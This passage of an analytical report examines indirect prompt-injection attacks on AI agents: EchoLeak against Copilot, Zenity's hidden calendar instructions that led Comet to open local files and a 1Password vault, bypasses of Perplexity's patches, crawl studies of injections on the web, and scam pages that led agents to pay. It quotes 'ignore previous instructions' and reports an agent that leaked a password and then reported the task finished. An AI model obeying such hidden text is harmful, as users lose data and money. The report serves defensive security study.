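The attack could have exposed anything in the model's context: the chat so far, the documents Copilot had fetched for the question, and details that Microsoft loads in advance, such as names. The attacker would not have received the whole mailbox at once, but presumably a little of whatever the employee was working on each time Copilot retrieved the email.

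Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft has since begun stripping images and the variant links from content arriving from outside.

Aim's statements conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But in the Q&A on its *EchoLeak* page, Aim Labs blames Copilot's default configuration and says an organisation can set Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting worked as described, it would have kept the malicious email away from the model, but it would also have stopped Copilot from answering questions about messages from clients.

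### Comet: a calendar invitation and the user's own files

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. If a user asks the agent to accept a meeting, it will read the page, click buttons and open other pages, using the accounts she is already logged in to. Like any browser, Comet can also display files stored on the computer if someone enters the right kind of address. In an ordinary browser only the user does that, but Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* research began with the discovery that Comet's agent could do it too.

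The invitation Zenity sent looked like one for a job interview, with names, an agenda and a time. It also contained instructions below a long run of blank lines, where a person would find them only by scrolling down. Zenity had extracted the standing instructions that Perplexity gives Comet's model, and it wrote the hidden text to imitate the format in which the model normally receives reminders and clickable buttons. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent treated the hidden text as part of the task and went to a website that Zenity controlled.

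Further instructions on that site presented a search of the user's computer as a treasure hunt. They were in Hebrew because Zenity had found that switching languages helped it get past Comet's safeguards. The agent looked through the folders, opened a file of passwords and visited a web address into which it had put the file's contents. In what Zenity calls "intent collision", the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan, so opening her files seems to be a step towards accepting her meeting.

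Comet's safeguards against injected instructions stopped none of this. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning, but only after the data had left. In another, the agent worked in the background while the calendar stayed on screen, and no warning appeared.

Zenity used two Google accounts of its own, one as attacker and one as victim, and a file of dummy credentials. It revised the invitation until it worked reliably with many everyday requests. Zenity points out that so much trial and error gives the vendor a good chance to spot an attacker. Once the invitation works, though, the attacker needs to send only one to each victim.

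Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. In January 2026 Perplexity changed the browser's code to stop the agent from opening local files. Within four days Zenity had got around the block by adding a prefix to the file's address. Perplexity issued a second patch in February, and Zenity confirmed that it worked. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later overview of its browser research, describes another bypass, which adds an ending to the address. Zenity reported that one too, but does not state there whether Perplexity had closed it. A block in code works whatever the model decides, but only against the forms of address that its programmers anticipated.

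### Comet and the 1Password vault

Passwords are a more valuable target than most files. In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password, a password manager, so that users could log in to websites more smoothly while Comet worked for them. Signing in to 1Password on a new device takes both the account password and a long Secret Key, so a thief who has only the password cannot sign in that way. But on the user's own machine, Zenity's tests found that the 1Password browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and, while unlocked, automatically signed the browser in to the 1Password website.

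That default is reasonable if the only one using the browser is the person who unlocked it. In Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* post, a user asked Comet to handle an invitation, and the agent opened the vault's website, searched for an entry, revealed the password and sent it out in a web address. It then returned to the calendar and reported the task finished. In a longer version of the attack, the agent changed the account password to one the attacker had chosen and sent the attacker the Secret Key and the user's email address, which is enough to take over the whole account.

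Zenity notes that two-factor authentication would have stopped the attacker from signing in with these details, and that a company's single sign-on system would have blocked the password change. Neither would have prevented the agent from reading out individual passwords, because the user had already logged in.

1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, write that the attack breaks neither 1Password's cryptography nor its vault design. They add that the extension fills in a password only on the site it belongs to, handles one item at a time, and always asks before filling in a credit card. These limits do little against Zenity's attack. The agent could read the stolen password on the vault's website, so it did not need the extension to fill it in. Hall and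 Sen accept that an agent on that site can view and edit what a signed-in user can. The one-item limit also matters much less once the attacker owns the account.

1Password responded with a setting that turns off automatic sign-in and an option to ask the user before filling in any login. Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users block it from sites they choose. Zenity judges that either blocking the agent from 1Password or using both 1Password settings together would have prevented the entire attack. But users had to turn on the site block and the 1Password settings themselves. A Comet user who never opened the settings page got the block on local files automatically, but only the improved detection and extra confirmations protected her 1Password vault.

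### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In a June 2025 note on EchoLeak, the programmer Simon Willison calls the mechanism these attacks share the "lethal trifecta". A system is vulnerable to this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. An assistant without private data has nothing to leak, and a stranger cannot reach one that reads only what its user writes. Copilot and Comet combined all three in one process, so anyone who could email the user or invite her to a meeting could also send instructions to her assistant.

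Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses the privileges of a more powerful one. Copilot is the more powerful program in this comparison, known as the "confused deputy".

Since the theft needs all three elements, a vendor can prevent it by removing any one of them. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack. It expects some injections to get past the first kind and tries to ensure that they do no harm. For example, a company can block Copilot's access to files with certain labels. Microsoft also blocks known ways of sending data out, and in Outlook, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

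Which element a vendor can remove depends on the product. In the EchoLeak scenario, Copilot mainly had to answer questions on a screen, which it can do without loading images from strangers' servers. Microsoft could therefore block that route for leaking data and lose very little. A browser agent has to visit web addresses, almost any of which can carry data to the site's owner, and it has to read pages that strangers wrote. Perplexity could therefore only restrict access to private data. It blocked the agent from local files for everyone, and from the vault for users who changed a setting. The agent can still reach the other accounts users are logged in to.

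Blocking the routes by which data can leave does not help when the attacker wants an action instead of data. The attack with the forged plumber's invoice requires only an assistant that can read email and make payments. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. Those messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would come from the user's own account.

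### How this differs from phishing a person

A phishing email works only if the recipient opens it, believes it and acts on it, for instance by typing her password into a false login page, and a colleague or a bank may warn her before she does. With EchoLeak and the Comet attacks, she only had to make an everyday request. The assistant read the message for her, including the part below the blank lines, and then acted in sessions where she had already logged in. Zenity named its family of attacks PleaseFix after ClickFix, in which a fake error message persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computers, but PleaseFix works without persuading a person.

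Aim developed EchoLeak in stages. An early version needed the employee to click a link, and another needed her to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. Either step could have made her suspicious, and the final version required neither.

In other respects, an assistant is a harder target than a person. A phisher can write to anyone with an email address, but a hidden instruction for Comet can affect only people who use that browser and let it accept their meetings. It also takes more skill to write than a phishing email. Aim had to get past several defences in a row, and Microsoft could repair each one.

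Repairs also reach everyone at once. Microsoft ended EchoLeak for all its customers by changing its own servers, but no company can make all its employees less gullible at once. Reddy and Gujral count more than 10,000 companies using Copilot by mid-2024. Before the change, one well-tested email might have worked at a large share of them, because copies of the same assistant are likely to make the same mistake. People vary more in how wary they are, so when a phishing email fools one employee, another will report it.

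### New attacks after the patches

ChatGPT can connect to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and other services, which gives it much the same access as Copilot. The security company Radware found a zero-click flaw called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent and reported it to OpenAI in June 2025. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click*, OpenAI confirmed on 3 September that it had fixed the flaw. According to later coverage, Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported a second set of flaws, called ZombieAgent, that same month. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates OpenAI's fix to mid-December and the publication to 8 January 2026. Like ShadowLeak, the attack began with an email and a user who asked ChatGPT to do something with her Gmail. Radware (2026) warned that it could also give an attacker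 lasting control of the agent and spread through an organisation.

LayerX, which sells browser security, tested six AI agents with a web page instead of an email, so the user had to visit the page and ask her agent to solve the puzzle on it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and then directed the agent to copy login credentials from the user's GitHub account. All six agents, including Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, copied the credentials, which in the test were a harmless text file. Mascellino (2026) reported the results in June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and noted that none of the agents flagged the theft as a violation of its rules.

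These tests are better evidence of how widespread the weakness was than of whether patches last. LayerX reported its attack on Comet on 20 October 2025, two days before Zenity reported its own and months before Perplexity's fixes. Perplexity closed LayerX's report without acting on it. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, three smaller companies did not respond, and LayerX says Anthropic's patch failed.

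In August 2026 Zenity published another email attack, this time on the Claude extension. When a user asked Claude to summarise her latest messages, invisible instructions in one of them led it to run the attacker's code. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how the code copied her mail and shared her Google Drive files with the attacker. The attacker could also get into her Slack or X account, even though nobody had connected it to Claude, by requesting a password reset and having the agent pass him the code that arrived in Gmail.

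Anthropic had classed Zenity's reports as "informative", and SecurityWeek reported that the attack remained unpatched. A related attack on Atlas also remained unpatched. In that attack, a planted comment on X led the agent to send phishing messages to all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. SecurityWeek explains that OpenAI cannot easily patch it because it uses the browser's intended ability to read one site and act on another.

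Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another Copilot flaw, from 2026, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through "command injection", a term Microsoft had also used for EchoLeak. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers. The description does not specify whether the flaw involved hidden instructions.

### Demonstrations and crimes

In all of these cases, researchers attacked the products to show that it was possible. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it targeted a product in commercial use. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in June 2025.

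Two entries in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, suggest that real users were harmed, but neither is good evidence of that. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* says data was stolen before OpenAI's patch, but its text is labelled as AI-generated and names no victim. Radware's announcement describes what the flaw could do, and eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* calls the attack a demonstration. The second entry, *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft*, refers to "direct harm", although Zenity describes only tests on its own accounts.

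It is harder to be sure that no thief used these routes, because an employee who sees a broken image has no reason to report it. Microsoft was more likely than its customers to notice, since the stolen text would have passed through its own Teams service, but it also had an interest in finding nothing. The researchers have the opposite interest, because Aim, Zenity, Radware and LayerX all sell protection against such attacks. There is still little doubt that the two main attacks worked, since Microsoft rated EchoLeak as critical and Perplexity reproduced the attack on local files before fixing the flaw.

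In terms of routine activity theory, the demonstrations show a suitable target and several guardians failing, but not a likely offender. Password thieves may have had little need for this method so far, because they can already buy an infostealer that collects passwords from thousands of machines. The email attack requires them to write a message that gets past Microsoft's filters and then wait for the user to ask the right question.

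## How common are hidden instructions on the public web?

Researchers can look for offenders more easily on the public web than in private inboxes, because anyone can download much of the web. Common Crawl, a free archive, publishes a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month, and several teams have searched it for text written to take control of AI systems. They found thousands of examples, but very few seem intended to obtain anyone's data or money.

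### One page in 124,000

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses (URLs) on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 snapshot. Their program looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, and two reviewers removed them. The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet directly and so find servers that no other site links to. In total, the team confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

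Dividing the number of those pages by 1.2 billion gives a rate of about one URL in 100,000. That slightly overstates the rate, because the team searched Censys and Shodan only for pages that matched its phrases. Common Crawl alone supplied 9,676 pages, or one URL in 124,000. Those pages were on 285 hosts, or one host in 87,000.

At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across such a text about once in three and a half years, while a million such agents would together come across about 800 a day. But agents find pages through links and search results, which attackers can influence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns whose operators first pushed their pages up the search results. One campaign used fake software documentation that asks agents for money, and an agent looking for that software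 would run a much higher risk than one in 124,000. An agent that keeps to well-known sites probably runs a lower risk, since Khodayari and colleagues found the lowest rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, although rates were raised even on some popular job-listing and shopping sites.

The rate also counts every text that tries to give an AI system instructions. Most of these instructions would do the agent's user little harm.

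### What the texts ask for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the texts by aim. Some have more than one, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
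| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Thirteen of the texts, fewer than one in a thousand, contain instructions meant to extract data. Nine are requests for the model's standing instructions, and four are requests for secrets such as keys. One of the 13 contains an instruction to email a copy of the model's prompt data along with "a limerick about cheese". Another 157 texts, listed in the table as disruption, contain commands such as one to delete a database.

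Many people who hide instructions in web pages are protecting something of their own. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator wrote about 80 per cent of the instances, and the most common targets were crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Some employers use their job advertisements to tell any AI that writes an application to begin it with "I AM A BOT". In routine activity theory, these employers are closer to guardians than to offenders, so a raw count of injections is a poor measure of the number of offenders.

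About 70 per cent of the instances are in places that a browser does not display, such as code comments and HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before each page. Including text hidden by its colour, size or position brings the share to about 87 per cent. Although hiding instructions looks suspicious, a header is also a sensible place for a message meant only for machines.

There are probably far fewer people writing hidden instructions than pages containing them. Just 54 templates account for 95 per cent of the instances, and half of the hosts carry the same one, an instruction to repeat a fixed text indefinitely. That suggests copying, or one operator with many servers.

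*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) found a similar mixture in the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI, almost all pointed agents to another resource, such as a file written for them. Thirty sites attempted an injection, 22 of them as pranks.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They drew 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers checked every answer by hand.

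How often the models followed the injection depended heavily on the page's format. When they received the page as plain text, they followed it in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the smallest models did so in 8 per cent. With the page's HTML code, the overall figure fell to 1.1 per cent. The code contains clues that the text is hidden, and without them the injection looks like an ordinary sentence. With the complete server response, models followed the injection in only 0.2 per cent of trials, but in about a quarter they produced no usable answer, mainly because the input was too long for them. In six trials, a model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway.

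These figures measure how well models resist mostly crude injections. Aim Labs revised its EchoLeak email until it got past Microsoft's defences, but nobody had tailored the request for random numbers to the models in this experiment. The models also had no tools, so an injection could spoil a summary but not move money.

The user's request can matter more than the wording of the injection. When Andrews tried her own test headers on three Claude models in October 2026, the models detected the instructions and by default did not act on them. But when the user asked them to follow the site's directions, they followed the injected instructions in 7 of 9 runs.

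### Google's 32 per cent

Google searched Common Crawl to learn what real attackers were trying to achieve. A first search for well-known phrases returned mostly research papers, security articles and other teaching material. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious text and check whether it fitted the page around it, and people reviewed what was left. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates Google's report to 23 April 2026.

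Some of the instructions were jokes, such as telling the agent to change its tone. Others were meant to add useful context to AI summaries, or to make them recommend the website owner's business over its rivals. Some were meant to keep agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed two kinds of instructions as malicious, those meant to steal data and those meant to destroy it. The attempts at data theft were especially unsophisticated, and the report's example came from a website owner running an experiment. Google saw no significant use of the advanced theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. It also described a command to delete all the files on a user's machine, which it thought was unlikely to work.

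Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gives no count for either month. If the count rose from 25 to 33, the increase could easily be chance, since counts of rare, independent events often vary by about their square root, here five or six. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be much too large to be chance, but it still might not mean more offenders, because one site owner can put a line on a thousand pages by adding it to a template.

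The figure is still some evidence that malicious texts were becoming more common. If they kept increasing by 32 per cent every three months, they would triple in a year but still be rare. The 13 attempts to extract data, for example, would become about 40.

### Scam pages and tools for sale

A fraudster wrote at least one such page. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 hidden prompts telling any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Its author used invisible type, split commands into pieces and repeated them in several languages. The page also decoded some of its text only after a delay, by which time a security scan might have finished. These methods are far more skilful than most of what Google found. But Unit 42's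 *Fooling AI Agents* says there is no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

The fraudster was targeting people who might buy the glasses. The AI reviewer was a guardian he had to get past, and he was not after anything it held.

Four of the 12 field cases that Unit 42 published in March 2026 contain instructions for an agent to spend money, by buying a subscription, making a donation, ordering running shoes or sending $5,000 through PayPal. An agent with a stored card could in principle do any of these. But it is hard to tell from the text alone whether the writer meant to steal or was joking. The PayPal account in the $5,000 case has the same name as one of the websites carrying the prompt, an odd choice for someone trying to avoid being caught. Another of the 12 cases contains an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times, and the same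 prompt appears in Khodayari and colleagues' collection.

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. In its data, the most common aim was to produce nonsense output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past content moderation (9.5 per cent). Unit 42 does not publish the total number of cases, so these percentages show each aim's share but not how common the attacks are.

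Forcepoint, another security company, found ten more injections on live sites in April 2026. Some were meant to commit financial fraud or steal keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani said the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do, and he considered a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise pages.

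Criminal forums provide more direct evidence of intent than web pages do. In August 2026 eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that criminals were advertising tools for building such attacks, some for about $150 a month. It drew on Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July. Sellers were offering generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions.

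One advertised tool hides instructions as white text on a white background, as in the altered plumber's invoice. Another creates a calendar invitation that tells the agent to upload data and then delete the instruction. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar before she accepts it. A third produced a PDF of an ordinary confidentiality agreement with an added instruction to send all spreadsheets to the attacker. Antivirus programs did not flag the file, but Proofpoint is not certain that an agent would process the instruction, because of where it sits in the file.

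An advertisement for a tool doesn't show that the tool works. Rapid7, a security company, notes that there is little independent verification of GhostGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, or of many similar products. Sophos, another security company, has seen more offers since January 2026 to hire or partner with people who can use AI for crime, but this is evidence of a general interest in AI rather than in hijacking agents.

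### What the scans miss

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that opt out of crawling, so it contains little social media and no private messages. It would not have picked up the EchoLeak email or the invitation that Zenity sent to Comet. A thief who wants the contents of a particular mailbox can send instructions to its owner, so he has little reason to post them on a public page and wait.

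A scan captures only what the server sends to a crawler, even on public pages. A site can show its instructions to agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers showed whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. She does not accuse these sites of hiding anything, but a site that can recognise agents could also send them different content.

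The search method is also more likely to find clumsy attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of their instances tell the model to abandon its task, but they found those instances by searching for phrases that say this. The search would probably have missed Aim's email, which read like an ordinary request to an employee, if someone had posted it on a web page. It might also have missed Zenity's Hebrew instructions. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound, and it could be further below the true number for skilled attacks than for pranks.

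### Few offenders, or late ones

One reading of this evidence is that few criminals are interested in attacking agents and that those few are not very good at it. The 13 attempts at data theft support this, as does the absence of published attack prompts from Google's results. Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have not changed their methods because deceiving people is still profitable.

The other reading is that criminals follow the spread of agents after a delay. Google expects this because attackers weigh costs against benefits. Injection used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often failed to carry out the attacker's orders. Agents have since become more capable and so more valuable to hijack, and criminals can use agents to make attacks cheaper. Routine activity theory would also predict this. Cohen and Felson explained rising crime without assuming more offenders, so a thief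 who now sends phishing emails could start writing hidden instructions for agents once enough of his victims use them.

The scans are fairly strong evidence that data thieves were rare on the public web in late 2025. The evidence for a delayed response is weaker, since it consists of a percentage without a count, a few scam campaigns and some untested products. But the calendar tool suggests that criminals are adopting the kind of attack researchers have demonstrated. Zenity published its invitation attack in March 2026, and by July someone was advertising a generator for malicious invitations.

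Khodayari and colleagues' data predate a year in which many more people began using agents, so repeating their search on a snapshot from late 2026 would be a better test. Andrews's scan, the closest substitute so far, still found mostly pranks. But she read only headers, so she would have missed instructions in the page itself, which is where Unit 42 and Zscaler found them on scam pages.

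## Web pages that tell agents to pay

A coding agent that needs an unfamiliar software library will typically search the web for it, read the documentation and follow its instructions. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described a scam that exploited this routine. The scammers used a fake documentation site to tell agents that a library would not work without a $3 licence, and gave them two ways to pay.

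### A licence for $3

The site claimed to document requests-secure-v2, a Python programming library. Its operator packed the page's code with phrases that developers or agents might search for, which pushed the site up the search results.

The instructions for agents were in two places that a human visitor would not see. One was a block of structured data, which websites include to help search engines understand a page. It listed the library as software on sale for $3, with a claim that buying a key would fix an error about a missing licence and a link to a card checkout run by Stripe. The other was text with much the same instructions, positioned far off the left edge of the screen. Zscaler thinks some agents may give structured data more weight than the rest of a page, though this varies between agents.

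An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could pay in ether instead. The page contained code to send about 0.0012 ether, worth a few dollars, to the operator's wallet. After the payment, the page displayed a fake key, which probably made the purchase look complete to the agent.

Zenity's calendar invitation had to get Comet to open a user's private files, which has nothing to do with accepting a meeting. Paying for a licence, however, is a plausible and common step in a coding job. A safeguard that checks for instructions that conflict with the user's request therefore has less evidence of an attack here.

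Zscaler traced the operator to ten GitHub repositories, each linked to a similar site. The repositories' names suggest errands people might well give an agent, such as watching for new trainers, booking restaurant tables or applying for visas. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that these sites also requested small payments, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

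Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects the operator chose sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A bank's fraud system looks for payments that are unusual for the customer, and a $3 software purchase seldom is. A spending limit restricts how much an agent can pay, whatever the payment is for, so a limit of $20 per purchase would allow a $3 payment but block one for $500.

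The small sum also makes each agent a poor target, since the operator would need a thousand payments to make $3,000. But the operator can use the same page against every agent that finds it.

### Four of 26 models paid

To test the page, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments. It ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real money, and set no spending limit. The agent's standing instructions were to help developers with coding problems and to decide for itself which tools to use. Zscaler tested the agent with 26 language models, and four of them paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B.

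That is 15 per cent of the models, but the attack's success rate may be different. Zscaler does not state how many times it ran each model, and one that refused once might pay on the fifth attempt. The share of working agents that are vulnerable may also differ, since some models are far more widely used than others. The weakness was not confined to old models. Meta had released both Llama models in 2024, but Gemini 3 Flash was less than a year old.

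The missing spending limit probably made little difference, because most limits would allow a $3 payment. The agent's freedom to pay without asking mattered more. Banker advises users to require human approval for every payment. A developer who saw this request might have wondered why a library she had never heard of needed a licence.

### A fake DeBank

The other campaign Zscaler reported sought an agent's trust rather than its money. DeBank is a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Someone set up a copy of its website at an address that combined DeBank's name with the ending "auction". Hidden text near the bottom of the page told language models to ignore their earlier instructions, treat the site as the authoritative source on DeBank and rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login". It also told them not to mention the word "Auction", and listed false signs of quality, including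 a user trust score of 9.9 out of 10.

Zscaler removed the payment tools from its agent and asked the same 26 models which sites they would trust for DeBank. The results depended on what else the models had to read:

| Material given to the model | Models that trusted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the genuine one | None |
| The fake site and other sources, without the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
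| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The fake site misled two of the 26 models, each under a different condition. Models that saw only the fake page had little evidence against it beyond its odd address and hidden text, but 25 still did not trust it. No model was misled when it could compare the fake site with the genuine one. An agent's maker can make this comparison possible without improving the model, for instance by supplying a list of known addresses.

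An agent that trusts the wrong site can do harm without paying anyone, by passing the address to its user or saving false information that it later retrieves to answer another question. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a similar case involving shoppers. The shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed. Fraudsters set up copies of the site, and in June a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shopping questions. RUSI does not mention any hidden instructions, and the copies may have needed none because there was no longer a genuine site to compare them with.

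### No confirmed victim

Payments to a cryptocurrency wallet are public. The wallet on the fake documentation site had received some, but for larger amounts than the 0.0012 ether that the page requested. Zscaler says the operator may have used the same wallet in earlier attacks. Its post therefore shows no confirmed case of an agent paying outside the test, but it does not rule one out, because card payments through Stripe leave no public record.

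OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in its incident monitor, goes further than its source by referring to "financial losses" and classing the harm as realised rather than potential, in text labelled as AI-generated. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* could also give the impression that the harm has already occurred, but the only agent payments the article reports were made in Zscaler's test.

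The operator was still targeting people too, since a developer who opened the page in an ordinary browser saw the same demand for a licence, with the same choice of card or cryptocurrency. Any real victims may have been human, and a developer who did her own searching could have lost the same $3. The hidden text gave the operator a second way to make the sale if an agent did the searching for her. Khodayari and colleagues found that instructions to agents were scarce and mostly harmless across the public web, but this page is a clear case of a likely offender.

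### What a signed mandate proves

When an agent buys something, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out. Several companies want a standard way to prove what the shopper authorised. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*.

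The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has approved. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the firms handling the money that the agent may pay for them.

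Suppose a user wants shoes and is there to approve the purchase. Her agent adds a pair to a basket, and the merchant signs the basket, which fixes the goods and the price. The agent then passes the details to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model may operate. The user reads the basket there and, if she agrees, signs both mandates. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the basket's contents, ties each mandate to that basket, so the agent can't use her approval of one basket to pay for another. The merchant and the payment firms check all this with ordinary code, which gives the same answer whatever text is on the product page.

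The user can also sign conditions in advance and leave. AP2's example is an order to buy two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The conditions include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate would also need the agent's secret key to use it. The tokens stolen from Drift had no such protection. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant and payment firms check that the purchase meets the conditions. The specification recommends that the conditions expire as soon as the task allows, and it forbids the agent to reuse them unless the previous purchase was rejected.

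A valid mandate is thus good evidence that the user approved this basket, or these conditions, and that nobody altered them afterwards, but not that the merchant is honest or that the agent had good reasons for its choice. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar distinction: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." AP2 does not cover how an agent works out what its user wants and fills in the mandate accordingly.

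Whether a mandate blocks the purchase of the fake $3 licence depends on its conditions. If a developer had authorised her agent to buy any programming tool for under $10, the licence would qualify. If she had limited payments to named sellers, the firm holding her card details should refuse to release them, even though the scammer, as the merchant, would accept the order. None of these checks apply to an agent that can send cryptocurrency straight to a wallet without a mandate.

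### A valid payment for the wrong shoes

Debi, Zhu and Gupta tested this weakness in January 2026 for their paper *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping system on an earlier version of AP2, with four agents that acted for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the firm that stored users' payment details. All four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the shopper asked for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes and was present to approve each step.

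In one attack, a dishonest merchant added an instruction to a product description, such as to always rank that product first. A shopping agent read the description while comparing shoes. It ranked the merchant's product first in all ten trials with the instruction, and never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten trials without it. In six of the trials with the instruction, the ranking plainly contradicted the shopper's request, such as for a particular brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so it is harder to be sure that the instruction caused the ranking.

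The merchant influenced the choice before there was anything to sign, so nobody had to forge a signature, and every mandate that followed was valid. The protocol would protect an order for the wrong shoes against any later tampering. This is the most important point in the study, and it does not depend on the exact success rate.

In the other attack, a dishonest user typed instructions meant to make the system reveal other customers' details. The attack exposed another account's data in two of ten trials and partly succeeded in three more. In a typical failure, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's data without checking again. The fault seems to lie more in how the researchers built their system than in the idea of mandates, because they had left an identity check to a language model. Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026 according to Eco's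 *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, requires ordinary code for verification, whether or not the firm responsible also uses an AI agent.

Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely. If the merchant's trick worked three times in four, about one in 18 such experiments would still show ten successes out of ten. Two exposures in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. These figures account only for chance. The study also used one model, one shopping request and prompts that the researchers wrote by hand, so the results may not carry over to other models or purchases.

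The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the product came first in the list, and did not measure how many shoppers would have bought it. A person who had asked for one brand and saw another in the basket could refuse to sign, and the trusted surface exists to give her that chance. A user who had signed her conditions in advance would not see the basket, but the study did not test that mode.

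### Who bears the loss in the United States

How payment law treats a payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it. That is hard to determine when an agent has been deceived, because the customer gave it authority to make payments, but not to pay a thief.

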